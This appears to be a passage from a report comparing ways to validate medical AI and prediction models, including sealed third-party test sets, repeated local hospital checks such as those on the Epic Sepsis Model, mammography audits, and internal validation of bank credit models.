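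The pass mark for most tests is 80%, according to the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, so a laboratory that gives one answer for each of five samples can get one wrong and still pass. A laboratory that fails must correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance. The first time this happens, CMS may order only training or technical help. CMS loses that option under the rule *Condition: Successful participation*, also on FindLaw, if patients are in immediate danger, if the laboratory can't show that it has acted on the problem, or if the laboratory has a poor record.

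### Where the right answers come from

The "known" answers in these tests are not completely certain. For bacteria, a programme grades each response against the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. This consensus can be wrong if most laboratories make the same mistake.

For measurements such as cholesterol, programmes often compare a laboratory only with others that use the same instrument and method. Peterson and colleagues warn that a whole group can then pass even though its method reads consistently too high or too low. For LDL cholesterol and the blood-sugar marker HbA1c, which doctors use to adjust treatment, they report that several methods differed from the reference method. A programme that takes its answers from the laboratories it tests has the same problem as the shared database in the earlier invented example,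 even though it is organisationally independent of them.

Peterson and colleagues recommend supplementing routine rounds with small studies that use fresh frozen samples from a single patient. Manufactured samples can behave differently from real blood, which is one reason programmes compare laboratories with others that use similar methods.

### Whether the testing improves results

Laboratories get better at the tests over time. *Evaluation of a worldwide EQA scheme for complex clonality analysis* studied laboratories that look for signs of lymphoma in immune-cell genes. Those that had taken part in the scheme once scored about 90%, and those that had taken part five times scored nearly 99%, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two gene types. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* found that laboratories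 measuring malaria drugs were 41% closer to the target values in the last round than in the first, on a standardised scale.

Scores can rise without patients getting more accurate results, because staff become familiar with the forms and samples, and some weak laboratories stop offering a test rather than keep failing it. As of 2008, Peterson and colleagues could find no study that clearly showed fewer errors on patients' samples. They report better evidence that failures lead laboratories to fix problems. In one College of American Pathologists study, laboratory directors investigated repeated failures, and half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with an instrument or method. Only 4.4% of the failures came from the test materials or format.

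*Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) provides the most direct evidence on whether laboratories treat test samples specially. The researchers sent up to 42 certified laboratories the same blood twice, once openly as a test and once disguised as a patient's. Results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the open samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. The researchers estimate that about 60% of laboratories made a special effort on the open samples.

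A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every laboratory had the average error rate and its errors were independent.

| | Open samples | Disguised samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one result is unacceptable | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| Chance of passing a five-sample round | 98% | 78% |
| Chance of failing at least two rounds in three | 0.1% | 12% |

Real errors probably cluster in a few laboratories, so the table exaggerates the effect on a typical laboratory. Parsons and colleagues concluded that most of the differences were too small to matter clinically and would probably not change laboratories' overall standing. They still suggested using occasional disguised samples as a deterrent. The study is 25 years old and covers only one substance, but it is a good reason to doubt any test that participants can recognise.

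### Three ways to test software

Software is in some ways easier to test than a laboratory. A tester can run thousands of stored cases through it in days without putting patients at risk, and repeat the test whenever the developer releases an update. Bringing the cases and the software together is difficult when the hospital wants to protect its patients' data and the vendor its code. ITU's group describes three ways to do this.

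| Arrangement | Who holds the cases | Where the software runs | What the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | The testing body | On the testing body's computers, with no internet connection | The score |
| Interface | The testing body, which sends them out one by one | On the vendor's own computers | Every case, but not the answers |
| Federated | The hospitals where they originated | Inside each hospital | The score |

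The interface arrangement suits vendors who don't want to hand over their software, but it is the easiest to cheat. A vendor could store the cases, pay people to label them and train its next version on them. It could also enter one model to collect cases for another. ITU's group therefore wants new cases for every round and all competitors tested at the same time, which is expensive. The group suggests that artificially generated cases might reduce the cost if they are realistic enough.

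The federated arrangement keeps patient data in the hospital, but it requires trust in more parties. A hospital with access to the software could copy it by feeding it many cases and recording its answers. The hospital could also subtly alter its images to make a competitor's product fail. Sealing the software in a container and logging every use would make both harder.

All three arrangements need someone to decide what the right answers are. ITU's group leaves this to panels of specialists for each disease and admits that there will always be conflicting "schools of thought" about whom to appoint. Its document contains designs and recommendations but no tests of named products.

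### Sweden's breast-imaging platform

Sweden has built something close to the closed arrangement. *VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for testing software that looks for cancer in mammograms. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm holds the clinical data, and a company called Collective Minds runs the software in a private section of a commercial cloud. Engineers from each vendor install their product and confirm that it works. The vendors lose access before the software analyses the patients' images, and the researchers never get access to the vendors' code.

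The pilot used images from three Swedish regions. It selected 8,080 women with breast cancer and 36,339 without, and its database held 105,706 examinations. It tested three commercial products: Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Therapixel MammoScreen and Vara.

The right answers come from Sweden's national breast cancer register, to which hospitals report every diagnosis. An examination counts as a cancer case if the woman is diagnosed within a set time limit afterwards. Most cancers diagnosed within three months are ones that the screening radiologists spotted, so if the tool flags a cancer they missed, a three-month limit would count this as a false alarm. A three-year limit allows more time for missed cancers to be diagnosed, but it also includes some cancers that had not started to grow when the woman was examined. The database stores the dates of both the examination and the diagnosis so that researchers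 can compare different limits.

This is a much stronger reference standard than the panel of radiologists in the mammography test that Lebovitz and colleagues described. It depends partly on radiologists' decisions, which affect who has further tests and when. But a cancer that every reader missed can still enter the register when it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening.

About 18% of the women selected for the platform's main comparison had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, which would inflate each product's positive predictive value. The researchers therefore also included all examinations from 2017, about 2.7% of which were followed by a cancer diagnosis within three years.

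Cossío and colleagues describe how the platform works but do not report how accurate the three products were. *Incubator for national platforms for systematic validation of AI in diagnostic imaging*, a summary the project's members wrote for their funder, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, reports that the platform had evaluated four vendors with data from five regions by the end of 2024. The same project set up smaller platforms for pathology and stroke imaging. The platform shows that competing vendors will agree to be tested on cases they can't see, which many people doubted, but it has tested few products.

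The people who run the test can also have conflicts of interest, even though vendors have no access to the images. Karolinska Institutet (2023) disclosed that some of the researchers worked for medical imaging companies or held patents on mammography technology. The scientific leaders also lead the national society for breast radiology, so they are well placed to earn the trust of Swedish hospitals.

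### Britain's COVID-19 chest images

Britain tried a similar idea during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 NHSX, then the health service's digital unit, set up the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database with the British Society of Thoracic Imaging, the Royal Surrey hospital trust and the technology company Faculty. Hospitals contributed chest X-rays and scans. NHSX offered part of the collection to researchers and companies to train their software and kept the rest to test it.

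The reference standard was mainly a swab test for the virus, which provides independent evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. However, the swab detects infection, not changes in the lungs. It misses some infections, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. Software that correctly reported clear lungs in a patient who tested positive would be marked wrong.

In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 imaging software and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as their examples of ordinary pneumonia, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Testing on images from the same collection would not have exposed this.

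The NHS AI Lab, then part of NHSX, used the held-back images to try a testing procedure on a small number of models. It published the procedure as a blueprint for others, but this useful document gives little information about which products worked. Staff from the AI Lab and Royal Surrey also took part in an independent test of one breast-cancer product on images chosen to represent the UK, described in Cushnan, Young and colleagues' *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* (2023).

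### The American proposal

In a December 2023 article in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test models on patient data from different places and report how well each model worked for different groups of patients. Small hospitals that can't afford to test software themselves would benefit most.

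The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies, took up the plan. In October 2024 it published a draft scheme for certifying the laboratories. It based the scheme partly on ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and wanted each laboratory to disclose its ties to the developers whose products it tested.

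Disclosure mattered because the organisations with enough patient data to run a laboratory were often large hospital systems that also develop or invest in AI. The plan met political opposition, and CHAI put more of its effort into voluntary guidance. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published recommendations on how hospitals should govern and monitor the AI they use. The recommendations leave much of the checking to the hospitals, whereas the 1988 law requires medical laboratories to take an outside test.

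### Sealed sets leak and age

One objection to secret test cases is that a vendor who takes the test repeatedly can learn from its scores without seeing the cases. ITU's group warns that developers can submit a model many times and keep the adjustments that raise its score, even if those changes only help on that particular test set.

Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a product to a sealed set of 400 cases, and every version is really 90% accurate. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 93% on average, and the vendor could advertise that figure. Versions of one product usually make many of the same errors, so the best score would be inflated by less. The inflation would grow if the vendor used each score to design the next version.

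ITU's group recommends limiting the number of submissions, but the Swedish platform lets developers return continuously to check whether a new version is better, which Cossío and colleagues count as a strength. A platform could do both by keeping two sets of cases, one for feedback and one for testing each version only once, before sale.

Laboratory programmes have less trouble with leaks because they send new samples each round, and the rules for bacteria require the content to vary over time. Replacing thousands of mammograms is harder because the most reliable answers require years of follow-up. The Swedish pilot had diagnoses up to 2021 and used three years of follow-up, so its newest usable examinations were from 2018. Software sold today may have to read images from machines that weren't in use then. A shorter follow-up would allow newer images but make the answers less reliable.

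Language models that advise doctors or patients are especially hard to test with secret questions. Companies offer many of the strongest models only over the internet, so the tester has to send every question to the vendor through its interface and rely on the vendor's promise not to keep them. If the questions leak into training data, later scores are meaningless.

For HealthBench, released in 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations, published them and used one of its own models as the marker. The doctors' criteria make this a serious test, and publication lets others examine it, but an AI developer produced both the test and the model that marks it. MedHELM, which Stanford researchers released the same year, is closer to a third-party test because it combines public data sets with private ones from Stanford's own hospital records, which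 a vendor can't download and study.

### A pass in one place may not carry to another

The other main objection is that a national test measures how a product performs on the national test set, while a hospital wants to know how it will perform on its own patients. ITU's group accepts that medical AI often does worse at a new site. It adds that collecting more cases doesn't necessarily help, because a large set can still lack the right ones, such as elderly smokers or images from a particular machine.

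Differences in equipment alone can affect how well a tool works, because software trained on one kind of image processing may be less effective on another. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, therefore examined how mammography machines across the UK acquire and process images. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a 2025 study from the Swedish platform, deals with a related problem. Hospitals usually use a sample of past patients to choose the score above which a tool raises an alarm, but that sample may differ from the women they later screen.

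A tester might set the alarm level so that a tool flags 5% of healthy women. If another hospital's machines produce slightly sharper images that raise every score a little, the tool might flag 10% there. That would mean 500 more false alarms for every 10,000 healthy women screened, even if the tool's AUC stayed the same.

Supporters of third-party tests have two replies. The first is that hospitals can bring local cases to the central test. A hospital that joins the Swedish platform can send its own images, run the installed products on them and compare the results with its patients' diagnoses in the cancer register. The vendor still sees none of the data, and the hospital doesn't need its own computing equipment. But the cost rises with the number of images, and the hospital needs reliable records of who later developed cancer. Countries without a good register would have to collect those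 records themselves.

The second reply is that a sealed test is meant to be one of several. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) places tests on stored data in the second of four phases, after a review of the product's purpose and before clinical studies and continued monitoring. Clinical studies can measure things that tests on stored images can't, such as how radiologists behave when the software disagrees with them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 participants, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with half the radiologist workload. ITU's group also wants the choice of new test cases to be guided by problems that appear after a product goes on sale, since nobody can list in advance everything that might affect performance.

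These replies work best for images, because hospitals store them in the same standard format. Tools that read patient records, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for severe infection, are harder to test centrally. Hospitals record the same facts under different codes and at different times, so a central laboratory would have to translate each hospital's records before running the model, and mistakes in the translation could change the model's score.

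## The case for repeated testing at each place of use: hospital prediction models

Hospitals record the same facts in different ways, so many researchers think that before a hospital relies on a tool that reads patient records, it should test the tool on its own patients. They also want the hospital to repeat the test for as long as it uses the tool.

Van Calster and three other researchers made the statistical argument in their 2023 paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that a successful external validation shows only that a model worked for one group of patients at one time. Good results from dozens of hospitals would be reassuring, but they would not guarantee that the model will work at the next hospital or keep working at the first ones.

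### Why accuracy varies

Patients differ even between hospitals that admit them by the same rules. Van Calster's team cites a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, and every model ranked patients by risk more accurately at the cancer centres. Calibration varies even more. When researchers tested a model for predicting COVID-19 inpatient deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, actual deaths averaged 65% of the number predicted. At a new hospital, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

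Any model also ranks patients less accurately when they resemble each other. The median AUC of 104 heart disease models fell from 0.76 on the patients used to develop them to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike.

Measurements also differ between hospitals. One model for detecting hip fractures from X-rays reached an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients who were similar in age, weight and other traits, and whose X-rays were taken on similar scanners and ordered with similar priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from clues that might not be present at another hospital. Clinicians also record data differently. In one study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician,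 because clinicians defined the therapy differently and some asked more thoroughly. More careful measurement can even make a model's predictions worse if the model was trained on less careful measurements.

Then there is time. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared it with 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | 2001 | 2011 |
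|---|---|---|
| Average risk that EuroSCORE predicted | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted risk divided by actual risk | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Surgery had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the problem. A useful model can also make its own predictions wrong when patients it flags as likely to die get better care and survive.

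In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues point out that many hospital models use "operational inputs", such as which tests staff order and when, which reflect how a hospital works as much as how sick the patient is. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose testing models before every local deployment and regularly afterwards, as software companies already do with their own models. In *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, they suggest that models with operational inputs may not need external validation.

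That last step seems too strong, since a hospital deciding whether to buy a model can learn a lot from results elsewhere. Two of the group, Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, also signed the proposal for national assurance laboratories two months later, so they evidently think central and local tests can coexist.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but its signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from their record. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

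Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested it on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers measured 0.63. They also counted what would happen if the hospital sent an alert whenever the score reached 6, a setting within Epic's recommended range. The published totals give this table:

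| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every repeat alert. Doctors had given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught, so only one in every 38 alerts was for a patient whose treatment was late.

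Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they turn the model on. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

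The point about the 183 patients is fair, since some of them might have benefited. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caused the model to miss even more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The threshold also has no effect on the AUC.

Most of the disagreement about the AUC comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing varies between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies, and counted diagnosis codes only alongside signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. They also excluded scores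 from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A later Michigan study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found the model no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before treatment or tests began.

Michigan's result was itself local. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside studies of the model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. To find out why they varied, researchers from three universities compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the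 model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

### The newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the four, the study set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

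| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version had a higher AUC at every site than the original, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were also reasonably accurate this time.

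The differences between sites remain large. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because the same score meant different things at the two sites. The model again did worse at the two hospitals with more sepsis. Most alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

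The last row of the table makes the results look better than they are. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If we count those patients as missed, as the FDA statisticians suggest for photographs that an app rejects, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. An alert would have had little time to help these patients, but a hospital should know that the model doesn't cover them.

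Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 with the sepsis definition it was trained on, and 0.85 and 0.94 with two other common definitions. At every threshold, at least half of the alerts were wrong. Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives. One study of the original version reported fewer sepsis deaths after a hospital introduced its alerts, but Dutta and colleagues warn that this may be because the hospital started diagnosing milder cases.

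Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A local comparison might persuade some of them to switch.

Local adjustment also strengthens the case for local testing. Once each hospital has trained the model on its own patients, dozens of different models share the same name. A third party that tested one would learn little about the others.

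### How a hospital runs a local check

The Mass General Brigham study is a good example of a thorough check. The hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently from March to August 2024. During the silent run, the software calculated and stored scores every 15 minutes, but clinicians could not see them. The researchers then compared the scores with what happened to the patients.

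Testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, matters because a visible alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. The alert would then make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the prediction as correct. Wong and colleagues could not run their test silently because the four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. It is therefore easiest to run a model silently before a hospital depends on it.

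The hospital also needs enough cases. Van Calster's team repeats a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, here those with sepsis. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to follow roughly 3,300 to 6,700 patients. Even with 100 cases, if the measured sensitivity is 60%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

With so many patients, researchers usually use a computer query to identify sepsis cases from stored test results and orders, and check a sample by reading the full charts. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records. That is enough to catch a badly written query, but even if all 35 labels were right, as many as 8% of the rest could still be wrong. Since about 3% of their patients had sepsis, a random 35 would contain only about one case. A better sample would take a fixed number of charts from flagged patients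 and another from unflagged ones, where the missed cases are. Chart review also matters because the query's labels come from the same records that the model uses. If nobody suspected an infection or ordered a culture, the patient is labeled as not having sepsis.

An average across a hospital can hide units where the model performs worse. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They also calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift, but less than six months is a short time to look for it, given that EuroSCORE became inaccurate over ten years.

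If testing shows that the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. The simplest method multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. By 2011, EuroSCORE was predicting an average risk of 7.6% (odds of 0.082) when the true figure was 2.8% (odds of 0.029), so the multiplier would be about 0.35. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.088 after the correction, or a risk of about 8%. Every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so this method can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. The hospital should have such a model retrained or turn it off.

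Neither Van Calster's team nor Youssef's gives a figure at which to turn a model off, and a single figure would not suit every hospital. A hospital can decide how many false alarms it would accept for each case found, and doing so before it sees the results makes it harder to excuse a tool it has already paid for. In the first Michigan study there were about seven false alarms for each case found. A hospital with a limit of ten might have kept the model, while one with a limit of five would have had to raise the alert threshold or turn the model off. If the hospital counted only the 183 patients whose treatment was late, there were 37 other alerts for each of them, which is hard to justify.

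### The mammography audit

American breast clinics have checked their own accuracy against outside evidence for decades. Regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require each clinic to follow up every positive mammogram and compare the radiologist's reading with the pathology result. The clinic must do this audit for each radiologist and for the clinic as a whole. The FDA strengthened the audit requirements in a 2023 rule, and I-O Trak's *What data are facilities responsible for collecting and reviewing?*, a software supplier's guide, sets out the measures clinics must now calculate.

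Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women and calls back 1,000 of them for more images. Doctors diagnose breast cancer in 50 of those 1,000 within a year. The recall rate is 10%, the cancer detection rate is 5 per 1,000 women screened, and 5% of the women called back are diagnosed with cancer. Clinics need all three measures because each can mislead by itself. For example, a radiologist could lower the recall rate by missing cancers.

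Comparing breast image readings with pathology results is a true external check. The pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, so a blurred or misleading image can't cause the same mistake in both the reading and the result. The check is also routine. Inspectors visit every year, and the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) lists fines and suspension of the clinic's certificate among the possible sanctions for neglecting it. But the inspectors described in the report check that the clinic has a system for matching readings to pathology results, which is easier than judging whether the readings are good enough.

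The audit's main weakness is that women with normal readings rarely have biopsies. A clinic must review its earlier images when it learns that a patient has developed cancer, but it may never learn of a diagnosis made elsewhere. Sweden's national cancer register would record that diagnosis. The numbers can also be too small to be reliable, because federal rules let a radiologist continue to read mammograms with as few as 960 in two years. At the invented clinic's detection rate, a radiologist would find about five cancers in 960 mammograms, but chance alone could easily make that two or eight.

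Sepsis has no equivalent of the biopsy, so hospitals can't copy this audit exactly. But they could still trace every alert to an outcome and have someone outside the hospital confirm that they do.

### Registries for imaging AI

In late 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced Assess-AI, a registry that collects results from many sites using AI to read medical images. Hospitals send in the software's outputs, the radiologists' reports and details of the scans, with patients' identities removed. They can then compare their results with national averages and with those of similar hospitals. The registry also tracks equipment and software versions, which can help explain a sudden change in results. For example, if the software's outputs start to differ from radiologists' reports at one hospital a week after the hospital replaces its scanners, the new scanners are a likely cause.

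The registry is a weaker check than the mammography audit because it mainly measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report. Radiologists read the same image as the software, and some see its answer before they write the report. If they trust the software too much, agreement will rise even if accuracy doesn't. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* adds that a language model extracts the radiologist's conclusion from the report, which may introduce more errors. The registry lets hospitals review cases where the AI and the report disagree, but, as in the shared-database example, this doesn't reveal errors that both make.

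Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that only four health systems were fully connected at first, with dozens more on the way. In 2026 the ACR also approved its first formal guidance on how imaging departments should use AI.

### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they test them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. Of these hospitals, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some models on data from their own hospital or health system, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after introducing them. The share that had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in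 2024.

The averages conceal a wide gap:

| Hospitals that checked the accuracy of all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. About half of the hospitals invited answered the survey, usually through the head of information technology, and 15% of the users didn't know whether anyone had checked their models' accuracy. The survey did not ask what the hospitals had compared the models with, or on how many patients. A hospital that looked at 50 alerts and one that ran a silent test on 200,000 encounters could both have said they had checked accuracy.

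### Small hospitals

The gap in the survey supports the main objection to local testing, that many hospitals can't do it. Nong and colleagues found in the 2023 answers that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models themselves. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers think this last group tests more because building and testing a model take similar skills. A hospital that buys its models because it has no data scientists therefore also lacks the staff to test them.

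A small hospital with enough staff to test a model may still have too few patients. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest of the three definitions. At that rate, each would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases. Under the strictest definition, they had only 19 cases between them, and each would need nearly five years. By then, the hospital would probably have different patients, different equipment and a new version of the model.

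Small hospitals can share the work of testing. Mass General Brigham ran a single check for all nine of its hospitals. Independent hospitals could each run the same analysis and combine the results without exchanging patient data, as the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did. Nong and colleagues want public programmes to provide technical support, tools and training. But pooling averages out the differences between hospitals that were the reason for testing locally, so it works best among hospitals with similar patients and routines.

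The other reply is that a small hospital can still catch large errors. In a heart surgery unit that performed 500 operations in 2011, EuroSCORE would have predicted 38 deaths, and about 14 patients would have died. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that big, and the unit could have found it with a spreadsheet. Smaller errors, or a decline in how well the model ranks patients, would take many more cases to detect.

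A small hospital could therefore count predicted and actual cases itself and leave the finer measurements to a group of similar hospitals. It would still need someone to do the counting and someone with authority to turn the model off.

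## The case for an independent team inside the firm: credit scoring and bank models

Large banks already have internal model validation teams, staffed by people who didn't build the model. The team examines a model before use, compares its predictions with what later happens, and can demand changes. Supporters argue that an internal team checks best because it can read the code, ask a developer why the model uses a variable, find out how often loan officers overrule a score, and trace an odd result back to a faulty data feed. A third party that tests the model on a sealed set of cases sees only its answers to those cases.

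Lending suits this approach because banks already record whether borrowers repay. Missed payments appear in the bank's accounts whatever the model predicted, and the bank loses money, so it has a strong motive to find out why. The motive is weaker when a model leads the bank to reject people who would have repaid, because the bank never sees that mistake.

### What US law asks of a credit score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate on certain grounds, and Congress added age to the list in 1976. Age can help to predict repayment, so Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, lets a lender use it in a scoring system that meets four conditions. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), whose text was still current in July 2026, sets them out:

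1. The data must compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied "within a reasonable preceding period of time".
2. The developer must have built the system to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, such as reducing bad debts.
3. The developer must have used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary to keep it predictive.

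Under *Comment for 1002.2*, an official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a system must meet these conditions "in order to use age as a predictive factor". A lender may keep using a system that fails them, but the system then counts as "judgmental" and the lender may consider age only in limited ways. Regulation B therefore requires this testing only when a lender wants to use age as a predictive factor.

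The regulation also sets no deadline for revalidation. The CFPB says only that lenders must revalidate often enough to meet recognised professional standards. This leaves room for judgement, since a model of 30-year mortgages goes out of date at a different rate from a model of payday loans, but it also makes it hard to prove that a test is overdue.

Regulation B is stricter about scoring systems that a lender buys or builds from other lenders' data. The lender must validate such a system on its own customers as soon as it has enough of them. If the system fails, it loses its legal status for that lender, even if it works well for others. Van Calster's team later said much the same about hospital models.

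Small lenders, like small hospitals, can take years to collect enough outcomes to validate a model. If a credit union makes 1,000 loans a year and 2% of the borrowers default, it sees 20 defaults a year and needs five years to reach 100, the bottom of the range Van Calster's team suggests for validation. Regulation B calls for the test when "sufficient credit experience becomes available" but doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

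### Two checks on a loan portfolio

The CFPB gives two examples of how a lender might review a scoring system. One is to work out the delinquency rate for each range of scores. The other is to see whether recent applicants still resemble those the lender used to validate the system. An invented lender shows how the two can disagree:

| Score band | Share of applicants at validation | Share now | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
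|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| High | 30% | 20% | 1% | 1.5% |

Lenders often summarise a change in applicants with the population stability index. For each band, they subtract the old share from the new one, multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the bands. Here, the low and high bands each contribute about 0.04 and the middle band contributes nothing, for a total of 0.08. By convention, a total below 0.1 counts as stable, so this system passes.

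Yet borrowers in every band default 50% more often than the model predicted. The stability index can't detect this because it uses only applications and scores, which are inside evidence. Repayment data are outside evidence, and they show that the model still ranks the bands correctly but needs recalibrating. The index is faster, however. A lender can use it to detect a change in this month's applicants, who may take a year or more to default.

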